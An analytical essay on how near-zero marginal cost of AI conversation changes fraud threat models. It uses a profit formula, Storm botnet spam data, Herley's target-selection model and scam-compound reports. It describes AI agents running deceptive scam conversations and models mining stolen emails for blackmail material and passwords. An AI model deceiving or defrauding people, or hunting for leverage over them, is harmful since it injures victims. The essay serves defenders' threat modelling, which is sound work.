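# How near-zero marginal cost changes threat models for persuasive AI agents

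## What it costs to contact and persuade a stranger

A persuasive agent is an AI system that holds a conversation on its own to get a person to pay, believe or do something. Fraudsters, propagandists and harassers could always hire people to do this work, but wages limited how many strangers they could talk to. Language models can now do much of the talking for cents per conversation. The question is which harms this makes worthwhile for an attacker, and which remain too expensive for other reasons.

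A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what means and money they have. Defenders use it to decide what to guard against, and they usually leave out attacks that would cost more than they bring in. A bank may worry about an attacker spending a week personally deceiving its finance director, but hardly worry about the same attack on a customer with $400 in savings. It can safely leave out the attack on the customer only as long as a week of conversation remains expensive for the attacker.

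Marginal cost, the cost of one more contact or conversation after set-up, matters most here. Fixed costs are those an attacker pays regardless of how many people the attack reaches. One example is rent. Reuters reporters who searched a bombed-out compound on the Thai-Cambodian border found statements showing that its managers charged resident scam groups several thousand dollars a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026). A fake investment website is another fixed cost, and a cheap one. In an interview for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study that drew on 145 scam-industry insiders, a trafficking victim said a ready-made copy with source code cost a little over $200.

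Over longer periods, wages behave like a marginal cost, though they look fixed from one month to the next. A worker can keep up only so many conversations, so an operation that wants twice as many needs about twice the staff.

### From first message to cash-out

A scam by message has five stages. The attacker sends a first message, some people reply, a conversation builds trust or fear, the victim pays, and the attacker moves the money to where it can be spent (the cash-out). Gressel and colleagues divide the sequence into hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), an account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT, divides it into ping (outreach), zing (emotion) and sting (taking the money). Cash-out is a separate stage here because outsiders often do it and set their own prices.

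| Stage | Bulk email spam | Investment-fraud call centre | Scam compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Hijacked computers send the email | Outside advertisers place social media ads | A "developer" texts many people |
| Reply | The recipient clicks a link | The victim leaves a phone number | The victim texts back |
| Conversation | None; a web page makes the pitch | Junior agents, then senior ones, by phone | A "chatter", by text |
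| Payment | The web page takes a card number | The agent guides the victim through a transfer | A "killer" or a manager directs the transfer |
| Cash-out | A card processor pays the shop | Outside providers lend bank accounts | Launderers pass the money through chains of transactions |

The call-centre column is based on the Scam Empire leak, a large set of internal files from two fraud networks, one in Georgia and the other in Israel and Europe. Qurium's analysis of the files, *THE MILKING*, describes a "conversion agent" who rings a new victim, sometimes within minutes, and patiently helps with passwords and documents until the victim makes a first deposit of about $250. A "retention agent" then takes over and may stay in touch for six months or more. New retention agents have a "whisperer", a senior colleague who listens in and tells them what to say, so one conversation can occupy two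 employees.

The role names in the compound column come from *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers* (Hansen, 2026), in which a trafficked Indian worker called Akshit describes moving between all three roles. Most of the labour goes into talking to targets. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% collected the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed the other staff.

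### The profit condition

Suppose an attacker contacts one more person. The first message costs something whatever happens. If the person replies, the attacker also pays for a conversation and for the accounts and documents that it uses up, and a few of those conversations end in a payment. On average the contact pays when

**r(qV − c2 − a) > c1**

- **c1** is the cost of sending one first message.
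- **c2** is the cost of carrying on the conversation with one person who replies.
- **a**, the remaining costs, is the cost per conversation of what AI does not supply: accounts, phone numbers, proof of identity, a way to receive money.
- **r** is the share of people contacted who reply.
- **q** is the share of repliers who pay.
- **V** is the attacker's net gain from one payer.

The expression in brackets is the average value of a reply. If qV is smaller than c2 + a, each reply loses money on average, and sending more first messages can't make the scheme profitable, however cheap they are. Marketers' conversion rate, the share of people contacted who end up buying, is r times q. The expression leaves out fixed costs because they don't affect whether one more contact is profitable. They do affect whether the operation is worth starting, because an operation with fixed costs F that contacts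 N people earns N[r(qV − c2 − a) − c1] − F.

V is net of any fee that someone takes as a share of the proceeds, so such fees do not count again under a. The leaked files show how large they can be. Qurium's *THE HUNT* reports that the Israeli-European network paid its advertisers $1,000 for every victim who made a first deposit of about $250, because it expected the average victim to eventually hand over at least $14,000. Outside payment providers also charged 10 to 17 percent to move the money. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims’ Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one exchange in which a Georgian agent needed a bank account for a £7,000 payment and a provider supplied one, with a false invoice, within nine minutes.

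If all the money went through them, a victim who lost $14,000 left the network with a V of roughly $10,600 to $11,600. One in 14 people who registered made a deposit, so each registration was worth about $760 to $830 before the network paid its callers. The advertisers paid for first contact and bore the risk that nobody would deposit. Sums this large explain how a call centre could afford to spend months on one person.

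Most scams have far less money to spend. Suppose an attacker contacts 10,000 people at 1 cent each. If 2% reply (r = 0.02), there are 200 conversations, and if 1% of those end in a payment (q = 0.01), there are two payers. Each payer is worth $300 to the attacker. Accounts and similar expenses cost 50 cents per conversation.

With human staff at $5 per conversation, the scam takes in $600 and spends $100 on messages, $100 on accounts and $1,000 on conversations, so it loses $600. In the formula, 0.02 × (3 − 5 − 0.50) is −0.05, well below the 0.01 that a first message costs. If an AI agent handles each conversation for 5 cents, conversation costs fall from $1,000 to $10, and the scam makes a profit of $390 from the same two victims.

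Now suppose that platforms and banks make accounts harder to get, and a rises from 50 cents to $3. The scam then loses $110. It breaks even when a is $2.45, and if the AI agent cost nothing, it would break even at $2.50. Once conversation is this cheap, making it cheaper hardly matters, and whether the scam is worth running depends on the remaining costs.

### Web pages, wages and cents

In bulk spam, c2 is close to zero because sales happen on a web page that serves every visitor at a mostly fixed cost. Because a is also small, the condition simplifies to rqV > c1. An email costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so a spammer can profit from a conversion rate far below one in a million. However, the pitch is fixed, so it can't address a visitor's doubts or build a relationship over three weeks.

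Where people run the scam, c2 is wages. In Akshit's compound, a worker who brought in $10,000 in a month received $800 for working 15 hours a day, seven days a week, or a little under $2 an hour. Gressel and colleagues describe workers with dozens of conversations open at once. A worker with two dozen open, each lasting four days, finishes about 180 a month, so c2 is about $4.40. If each lasts a month, c2 is about $33. These rough figures leave out food, guards and team leaders, and they overstate the pay of the many workers who missed the target and received less or nothing. Akshit said that victims usually lost a few thousand dollars. At $33 a conversation and $3,000 a victim, more than one conversation in about 90 has to end in payment for the scam to profit, even if a is zero. Scammers who pay workers to talk therefore have to be selective about whom they talk to, which Cormac Herley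 of Microsoft modeled formally in 2012.

With AI agents, c2 falls to cents. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both seller and buyer in 1,200 conversations of a "free item, just pay delivery" scam, at about 2.5 cents per payment obtained, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Some of the cheapest conversation comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Once an attacker has downloaded such a model, nobody can withdraw it the way OpenAI could ban the Cambodian network's accounts.

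Squire notes that a working version of the scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, getting a fake account past a platform's text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo identification rules are strict. WhatsApp accounts averaged $1.02 worldwide. Gressel and colleagues report that compound workers often set up their profiles with purchased identities, which cost $70 to $100 each.

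How much an account adds to the cost of each conversation depends on how long the account lasts. If WhatsApp closes a $1.02 account after two conversations, the account adds 51 cents to each, more than thirty times what Squire's models cost to run. If it survives for 200 conversations, it adds half a cent. A platform that finds fake accounts quickly can therefore raise *a* even if the price of a SIM card stays the same.

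Scam compounds still rely on human workers, whether paid or captive, but software lets them spread the cost of each worker over more conversations. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that most of the scammers the company had banned were fitting AI into existing methods, chiefly to translate and write messages, and the Cambodian network of 2026 was still advertising for human "chatters". C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, examined a tool from the compounds that handles messages on 15 platforms, generates automatic replies and passes victims from one scammer to another.

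Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a commercial model. This seems inconsistent with the figures of $800 a month and 1.5 cents a conversation, but many workers get no pay, and a romance lasting weeks uses far more computing than a furniture sale completed in three or four messages. The interviews also date from 2025 at the latest, when access cost more. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) adds, from the same researchers, that compounds sometimes ransom their workers at the end, so a captive can bring in money twice. A newcomer has no captives to exploit, and AI also removes much of the fixed cost of starting out. Erin West, a former California prosecutor, told Greenberg that the work of a compound could now fit into a two-bedroom apartment.

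Using a person for the last step also raises the cost. The insiders all said that senior staff handle taking the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing that job for some time. If an AI agent talks to everyone and passes one replier in 20 to a closer whose time costs $20 per case (both numbers invented), c2 is about a dollar. That is a fraction of the wages for a long romance scam, but more than the few cents it would cost to use the AI agent alone.

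### Attackers who do not want money

A stalker, a harassment campaign or a government that wants to sway an election may seek no payment from the people it contacts. V then has no obvious dollar value, so the profit condition does not determine when the attacker will stop. An analyst can use the attacker's budget or cost per result instead. With a budget of B dollars, the attacker reaches B / (c1 + r(c2 + a)) people. The cost per result is (c1 + r(c2 + a)) / (rq), where q is now the share of repliers who do or believe what the attacker wants. For a fraudster, the profit condition holds exactly when the cost per result is below V.

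The Cambridge researchers found that the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Both apps display phone numbers, which reveal an account's country of origin, so a campaign needs accounts with local numbers. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign of demand from influence operations, though prices cannot identify the buyers.

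In the invented example, with *a* at 50 cents, $1,000 reaches about 8,300 people when humans hold the conversations and about 47,600 when an AI agent does. The cost per result drops from $600 to $105. Although conversation is a hundred times cheaper, the attacker reaches less than six times as many people because messages and accounts cost the same as before. Harassment can partly avoid this limit, since an abusive message may do harm without a reply, in which case the attacker pays only for the message and the account that sends it.

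## What measured spam campaigns earned and cost

For years nobody outside the spam business knew how many emails it took to make a sale. An IBM spokesman said that one network, Storm, was earning millions of dollars a day, but outsiders couldn't count sales made on the spammers' own websites. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that his group first thought of counting visits from its own campus to the advertised sites. The group instead infiltrated Storm and sent some of its customers to copies of its shops, as Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues describe in *Spamalytics* (2008).

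### Inside the Storm botnet

Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. A few master servers sent commands through "proxies", infected machines that relayed them to thousands of "worker" machines, which sent the emails. Storm automatically made a proxy of any infected machine that other computers could reach from outside, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and waited for workers to connect. During the experiment, 75,869 workers did. The researchers' software replaced the web links in the commands it relayed, so the workers sent Storm's usual emails with the researchers' links.

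One link led to a near-exact copy of an online pharmacy that mostly sold Viagra and similar drugs. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page. Another link led to an imitation of a greeting-card site that Storm used to infect new computers. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back once when someone ran it.

Their ethical rule was that the study should leave nobody worse off. The workers would have sent the same emails through other proxies, and they switched quickly whenever one of the researchers' proxies failed. The team sent no spam itself and collected no names, addresses or card numbers, and people who clicked reached a harmless site instead of a criminal one. The rule made the results less precise, because the shop stopped at the checkout. The researchers could count attempts to buy but could not tell how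 many cards would have worked.

| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Greeting-card campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Emails Storm tried to send | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Emails a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempts to buy, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy campaign got one attempted purchase per 12.4 million emails. The often-cited figure of one in 3 million counts only emails that a mail server accepted.

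Most of the emails probably never reached an inbox, so neither number measures how gullible people are. Mail servers rejected about three-quarters of them, and spam filters caught many of the rest. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than one pharmacy email in 14,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Many smaller mail providers seemed to have no effective filtering, and their users may have made up a large share of the visitors. A fraudster who finds a channel with weaker filters could get a far higher response from the same public.

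The share of visitors who complied also depended on what the website asked them to do. About one visitor in 12 ran the free greeting-card program, but only one in 376 tried to buy drugs.

### Eight dollars per million emails

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, an average of just under $100 each. That is $7.86 per million emails, and the spammer would have kept only part of it. Online pharmacies of this kind ran affiliate programmes, which supplied the website, took the payments and shipped the drugs. They paid independent advertisers a commission of 40 to 50% for bringing in customers. At 50%, the spammer would have earned $3.93 per million emails.

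In the profit condition, r was about one in 33,000, q was one in 376, V was about $49, and c2 and a were close to zero. According to a trade report that Kanich and colleagues cite, hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails. An advertiser paying $80 per million would have spent about $27,800 on this campaign and earned less than $1,400, which is nearly $1,000 in sending fees for each $49 commission.

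A message that costs less than a hundredth of a cent can still lose money. Postal advertisers paid $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, at least 3,000 times as much per message, but about 2% of recipients responded. At the lower price, each response cost about $12, which a business with a decent profit on each sale could afford.

Storm nevertheless kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues inferred that nobody was paying the retail price, because Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. Only the operators had a reason to run the greeting-card campaign, which recruited new machines. Its address lists had nearly the same mix of email providers as the pharmacy lists, and both campaigns included addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns, which may have been paid work for outsiders, showed neither pattern.

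Sending another million emails cost Storm's operators almost nothing. Their main expense was building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed took the equivalent of two or three good programmers. The operators could spread this fixed cost over billions of messages. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity. If so, the whole pharmacy campaign sent about 23 billion emails in 26 days and brought in about $7,000 a day. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously, sales would have been about $3.5 million a year, with roughly half going to the advertiser. A response rate of one in 12 million can support a business if the business owns its means of sending.

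### How firm the numbers are

These figures are all based on 28 sales. Kanich and colleagues give no confidence interval, but a Poisson interval, which is standard for counts of independent events, gives a 95% range of about 19 to 40 sales, or $5 to $11 in revenue per million emails. Even 40 sales would have earned an advertiser less than $6 per million, so chance alone can't explain the gap between earnings and the retail sending price. The interval does not cover differences between campaigns, products or years, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rates elsewhere.

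In a later study, *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues measured revenue in a way that did not depend on any one botnet. They noticed that affiliate programmes numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between the order numbers of two purchases showed how many orders came in between. Using 156 purchases of their own and some earlier records, they estimated that seven pharmacy programmes received over 82,000 orders a month and three sellers of counterfeit software over 37,000. These are upper limits, since the shops issued order numbers before they knew whether a card would be accepted.

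The 2011 work lowered the estimated average pharmacy order from $100 to between $57 and $95, depending on the programme. At $57, the estimate for GlavMed, the programme Storm advertised, the 2008 campaign would have brought in only $4.60 per million emails. But the new estimates assume that every customer bought one item in the smallest quantity, so $4.60 is better read as a floor. The 2011 work also showed that Storm supplied only part of the trade. GlavMed alone took in about $1 million a month in early 2011, and a rival called EvaPharmacy took in about $2.4 million.

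The third change is to the inference that sender and seller were the same business. The 2008 study had captured a few percent of the orders from one botnet working for one programme, GlavMed, which had many other advertisers. The inference therefore holds, at most, for the botnet and the advertiser, since the pharmacy behind them was a separate operation. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) reports that botnet owners often rented their botnets out to criminal organisations. Some customers evidently thought the fee worth paying, perhaps because they paid less than $80 per million or because they earned more from each victim than a pharmacy commission.

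Leaked accounts from another programme, Rx-Promotion, allowed a rare check on the method. They showed $609,000 in payments over 27 days in 2010, or $58 an order, against the researchers' estimate of $57. Refunds and disputed charges took about 10% of the money, and payment processing another 8.5%. After the advertisers' commissions, 44% of the original sum remained for drugs, shipping, administration and profit.

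### What spam cost everyone else

When spammers decide whether to send another million emails, they weigh their own income and expenses, not what the emails cost the people who receive or block them. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost firms and consumers almost $20 billion, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue.

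The $20 billion covers time spent deleting spam, important messages lost in junk folders, anti-spam services and extra servers. Email providers needed more than five times the server capacity they would have without spam, according to a passage of the paper that the New Statesman quotes. That passage describes the $20 billion as a worldwide total, but the paper's abstract describes it as the cost to Americans. If the abstract is right, the ratio is too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts spammers' income at around $300 million, which would bring the ratio down to about 67 to 1.

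Dividing these totals by the volume of spam gives a rough check on the Storm figures. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) gives a volume of about 100 billion spam emails a day. At that volume, revenue is about $5.50 per million emails, near the $7.86 from Storm. The cost to everyone else is about $550 per million, or a twentieth of a cent per email. That is trivial for a single email, and the total is large only because senders have no reason to stop at a few million.

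The same imbalance can arise with any form of contact that is cheap for the sender and takes up the recipient's attention. In the invented scam of the previous section, an AI agent made a profit of $390 from 10,000 contacts and two victims. If each recipient lost ten seconds, and an hour of their time is worth $15, the lost time comes to about $417. That exceeds the attacker's profit even before counting what the victims paid or the extra time lost by the 200 people who replied. A threat model that ranks attacks by what they earn will therefore underrate cheap mass contact. Because a scheme with a tiny profit can do a lot of damage, defenders may sensibly spend far more on stopping it than the attacker makes.

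The benefit defenders get from spending money depends on how easily attackers can adapt. Websites introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, partly to stop spammers from opening email accounts in bulk. Spammers responded by hiring people to solve them. The advertised wage fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009 as the work moved from Eastern Europe to India, China and Southeast Asia. In 2011, Yahoo was still receiving 2.5 million sign-ups a day and shut down about half of the new accounts within a week. Rao and Reiley were lukewarm about charging postage on email because spammers could adapt to that too. They saw more promise in putting pressure on the few banks that handled spam payments.

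### What a fixed message could not do

Storm varied every email to get past filters. Its workers filled in templates with names, subject lines and random text, but the sales pitch stayed the same. A visitor who doubted that the drugs were genuine had nobody to ask, and the web page could not offer another argument to someone who hesitated. Of the 10,522 visits, 10,494 ended without an attempt to buy. Spam also could not build trust over months, as the call centres did to get thousands of dollars from one person.

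A conversation could raise both q and V, and the Storm figures give a sense of how many extra sales it would need to produce. Talking to every visitor would have cost about $52,600 at $5 a conversation, the invented price for human staff in the previous section. To cover that, the advertiser would have needed more than a thousand extra sales at $49 each, or one for about every ten visitors. At the 1.5 cents per conversation that Squire's AI seller and buyer cost, the total would have been $158, and four extra sales would have covered it.

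That calculation applies to Storm's operators, who could send email almost for free. An advertiser who rented the botnet at $80 per million emails would have paid about $2.64 in sending fees for each visitor, over 170 times the price of the AI conversation. For the advertiser to break even, the AI agent would have had to sell to one visitor in 18, compared with the web page's one in 376. If the agent persuaded no more people than the web page did, each of the 28 buyers would have had to bring in about $1,000.

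## Why scammers who talk to victims had to be selective

Visitors who left Storm's pharmacy without buying cost its operators almost nothing. A scammer who pays for every conversation loses money on false positives, people who take up effort but never pay. Such a scammer earns more by ignoring many people who would have paid, because finding them costs more than they bring in.

### Choosing whom to pursue

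The standard account is Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). In its model, a fraction d of a population of N people, called the victim density, are "viable", meaning that this particular scam could get money from them. A viable person must have money, believe the story, and be able to send a payment that the bank can't reverse.

The scammer can't see who is viable, only signs of it, such as where people live or how they answer a message. Herley combines the signs into a single score, and the scammer pursues everyone who scores above some cut-off. The true positive rate, t, is the share of viable people above the cut-off. The false positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else above it. If each viable person pursued brings in V and each of the others wastes a conversation costing c2, the expected profit is

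**N × [d·t·V − (1 − d)·f·c2]**

Strictly, V here is the amount left after subtracting the cost of talking to the payer, but this makes little difference when V is much larger than c2. Accounts and other remaining costs (a) are added to c2, and the example below initially sets them to zero.

Lowering the cut-off raises both t and f. Plotting t against f for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the scammer pursues nobody, to the top right, where the scammer pursues everybody. It is steep at first, because the scammer starts with the most promising people, and flattens as the cut-off falls.

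Suppose the scammer lowers the cut-off slightly, so that t rises by dt and f by df. Per member of the population, the extra viable people bring in d·V·dt and the extra false positives cost (1 − d)·c2·df. The change is worth making as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so profit peaks where the two are equal:

**dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (c2/V)**

Suppose a scam works on 1 person in 10,000 and earns $2,000 from each victim, and each conversation costs $20, about ten hours of a compound worker's pay. The required slope is 9,999 × ($20/$2,000), or about 100. Someone at the cut-off must therefore show signs that are about 100 times as common among viable people as among others. Those signs raise the chance of payment from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which makes the expected return about $20, enough to cover the conversation.

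How many people clear that bar depends on how accurate the signs are. In Herley's main example, a scammer shown one viable and one non-viable person picks the viable one 90% of the time. At a slope of 100, this scammer pursues 5.18% of viable people and 0.029% of the rest. In a population of 10 million, the scammer finds about 52 victims and wastes about 2,900 conversations, for a profit of about $46,000. The scammer misses the other 948 viable people. Talking to all 10 million would reach them too, but it would cost $200 million and bring in $2 million.

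Talking to everyone is profitable when a conversation costs less than about dV, the average amount a randomly chosen person would bring in. Here dV is 20 cents, so at 20 cents a conversation the slope falls to about 1 and talking to everyone breaks even.

When viable victims are rare and each conversation costs $20, a scammer can lose money even when selecting targets with accuracy that would be impressive elsewhere. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) notes that mammograms catch about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. A scammer with the same two rates would find 940 of the 1,000 viable people but waste about 650,000 conversations on others, and would lose more than $11 million.

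### The implausible opening

In the classic "Nigerian" scam, a stranger emails about a hidden fortune and later asks for fees to release it. Sending the email costs almost nothing, and the scammer's work starts when somebody replies. The scammer therefore uses the wording of the email to do most of the sorting. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website cataloguing these scams named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country, although the story was already widely mocked. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would pay, but most of the extra replies would come from people who back out before paying.

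In the profit condition, a higher r therefore means a lower q. When each conversation costs $20, the best cut-off draws replies from about 1 person in 3,400, and 1 replier in 57 pays, so a reply is worth $35 on average. Suppose a better-written email draws replies from 82% of viable people and 18% of the rest, the point on Herley's curve where the slope is 1. Only about 1 replier in 2,200 then pays, so a reply is worth 90 cents but still costs $20 to pursue. The scammer gets nearly 16 times as many victims and loses almost $35 million.

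The arithmetic is sound, but there is little evidence that real scammers work this way. Herley counted the emails scammers sent but had no data on which ones succeeded. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that most Nigerian letters may come from beginners who rarely earn anything, while a few better-written letters make the money. On that view, a crude message shows only that its sender lacks skill or resources.

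The essay also offers simpler reasons for naming Nigeria. Some victims travel to meet their supposed partners, and a Nigerian gang can more easily stage a meeting with a fake minister at home than in Romania. Nigeria's oil wealth and reputation for corruption make the story easier to tell, and new scammers may have copied friends and relatives who had done well. The essay suggests checking whether many scammers elsewhere falsely claim to be in Nigeria, which would support Herley's explanation, though not conclusively. Copying is compatible with that explanation, since scammers can copy a letter that screens people well without knowing why it works, but they could equally copy one that screens badly.

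The call centres in the Scam Empire leak are better evidence of selectivity. They used the small first deposit to decide who was worth a senior agent's time, so they didn't need their advertisements to sound absurd.

### When victims are rare

If viable people become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls more than tenfold, because the required slope rises at least tenfold and the scammer has to raise the cut-off, pursuing a smaller share of a smaller group. In Herley's example, a victim is worth nine times the cost of an attack. When 10% of the population is viable, the scammer pursues 82% of them, so about 8% of the population become victims. When 1% is viable, the scammer pursues 34% of them, and the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. The drop is far steeper at lower densities. If a victim is worth 20 times the cost, going from 1 viable person in 100,000 to 1 in a million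 cuts the number of victims by a factor of 3,500.

The $2,000 scam would not be viable if the density of victims fell tenfold. At $20 a conversation, the slope would be 1,000, and a scammer facing 10 million people could expect about a dozen conversations and 0.2 victims. At 20 cents a conversation, the same curve gives about 36 victims and a profit of roughly $42,000. This rarer kind of victim would then be almost as profitable as the more common kind was for human staff.

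People are also safer, for the same reason, when they fall for different scams. Herley imagines splitting one group of viable people into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The share of viable people whom scammers find worth pursuing falls from 34% to 2%. If attacks cost a hundredth as much, the share in the 20 small groups would rise to about 68%.

Small operators can also run out of money before anyone pays. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 leads to a payment large enough to make the scam profitable on average. If each conversation costs $20, a scammer who has held 1,000 of them has spent $20,000 and has a 37% chance of having found no victim. A scammer who starts with $10,000 can afford only 500 conversations and will go broke before the first payment about 60% of the time. Herley concluded that such a scammer has to be much more selective than the formula suggests. At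 20 cents per conversation, $10,000 buys 50,000 conversations, and the chance of finding no victim is practically zero.

Scammers also have to find victims to learn which signs identify them. Working out a highly accurate set of signs might take hundreds of examples, but when victims are rare, a scammer can't find that many without already having good signs. Herley calls this a Catch-22. In the $2,000 scam, finding one victim at random takes about 10,000 conversations, which cost $200,000 at $20 each. At 20 cents each, they cost $2,000, which the victim's payment covers. An attacker with AI agents could therefore learn to pick targets more accurately at no net cost, by talking to people at random for a while and recording who pays.

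### Scalable attacks and rich targets

Two years before the Nigerian paper, Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, used differences in how costs grow to explain why so few people suffer elaborate attacks. Doubling the number of people attacked less than doubles the cost of a scalable attack, but it doubles the cost of a non-scalable one, such as researching and then telephoning one person at a time.

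An attacker who spends time on each target reaches far fewer people than a spammer. Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, figures that match Storm's pharmacy campaign. An attacker who spent $2,800 on minimum-wage labor, at one hour per target, would reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, this attacker would have to make about 900,000 times as much from each person reached.

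Better persuasion alone can't close that gap. In a phishing experiment that Herley cites, generic emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to look for people with far more to lose. This works only if those people hold a large share of the available money and the attacker can recognise them. Wealth and fame are both concentrated and fairly visible. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. The exact share depends on how wealth is modelled, but the argument holds as long as the minority is small and recognisable. Tailored attacks on everyone else were not worth the effort. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

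Each email in the campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Even if personalising every email multiplied sales by 4.5, it would have to cost no more than two or three thousandths of a cent per email to be worthwhile. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that AI may have overturned Herley's conclusion that personalising mass attacks does not pay.

AI has probably not made tailoring profitable for pharmacy spam. Even at a tenth of a cent per email, AI-written personal messages would cost dozens of times too much. In the invented scam from the first section, however, victims lose $300 and each first message earns 6 cents on average. If tailoring multiplied the number of payers by 4.5, it would be worth up to 21 cents a message. AI tailoring is therefore profitable for scams that earn cents per contact, which is much more than pharmacy spam earned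 but too little to cover a human researcher's time.

### How automation blurs the line

The Nigerian scam belongs to both categories because it begins with bulk email and then, in Herley's words, "devolves into a non-scalable effort in manipulation". Herley's 2016 paper counts any work an attacker must repeat for each target as non-scalable. By that strict test, AI conversation is still non-scalable, since every conversation uses some computing power.

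Whether an attack is scalable depends on how the cost per conversation compares with the cost of setting up. Suppose set-up costs $10,000. With human staff at $5 a conversation, going from 10,000 conversations to 20,000 raises the total from $60,000 to $110,000. With AI agents at 5 cents, it rises from $10,500 to $11,000. The AI operation starts to resemble a non-scalable attack only at hundreds of thousands of conversations, when computing costs more than set-up.

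Automation also makes it cheaper to find out who is worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have had to choose between using one crude method on millions of people and concentrating on a few valuable targets. Language models could let them do both. The researchers had models read half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. With no human help, a model found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. Models also found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool, with fewer false alarms.

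The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the standard tool. An attacker must still steal the emails first, but no longer needs a person to read each victim's correspondence. Herley's targeted attacker looked for outwardly visible wealth, while a model that reads private messages can find valuable material on people who look ordinary.

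However, scalable attacks bring competition. Herley argued that when many attackers can steal the same thing cheaply, its value falls, especially if they all need the same scarce help to turn it into money. Stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances because thieves had too few "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on, and could use each mule only once or twice. Scammers with AI agents would compete for the same mules and the same viable people. As conversation gets cheaper, V and d could both fall, which would bring back some of the need to be selective.

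### Whether chatbots make filtering unnecessary

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) were early to apply Herley's explanation to chatbots. They argued that the labour of persuading people who replied, not the number of replies, had limited human-run scams. Language models would remove that limit, so scammers would no longer need an absurd story to keep doubters away. A subtler, more flexible pitch would work on far more people than the Nigerian letter had.

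In the formula, cheap labour lowers c2 and a better pitch raises d, and both reduce the required slope. The table shows the effect of c2 alone on the $2,000 scam, using Herley's example curve and a population of 10 million. It leaves out set-up costs and the cost of the first messages, which is about $800 at the retail price of spam.

| Cost per conversation | Best slope | Viable people pursued | Others pursued | Profit at best cut-off | Profit from pursuing everyone |
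|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | 5% | 0.03% | $46,000 | −$198 million |
| $1 | 5 | 51% | 3.6% | $650,000 | −$8 million |
| $0.20 | 1 | 82% | 18% | $1.27 million | About zero |
| $0.02 | 0.1 | 99% | 64% | $1.84 million | $1.80 million |

Schneier and Raghavan are right about the bottom row. At 2 cents per conversation, close to what Squire's short conversations cost, careful filtering adds only about 2% to profit. At 20 cents, the scammer earns $1.27 million with filtering and nothing without it. Filtering becomes unnecessary only when the total cost of a conversation is far below dV. If each conversation also used up a $1 account, the scammer would be back near the second row, however little the AI agent cost.

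By the same formula, as the cost falls from $20 to 20 cents, the number of victims grows about 16-fold, while the number of people drawn into a conversation grows more than 600-fold, from about 3,000 to 1.8 million, nearly all of whom lose only time.

These numbers assume that the scammer can get as many people to talk as is optimal under the formula. At 20 cents, that means replies from 18% of the population, whereas postal advertisers got about 2% and Storm got one visit per 33,000 emails. A scammer who gets few replies would answer all of them and spend the savings on getting more. The real number of victims would therefore rise less than in the table until attackers find better ways to reach people.

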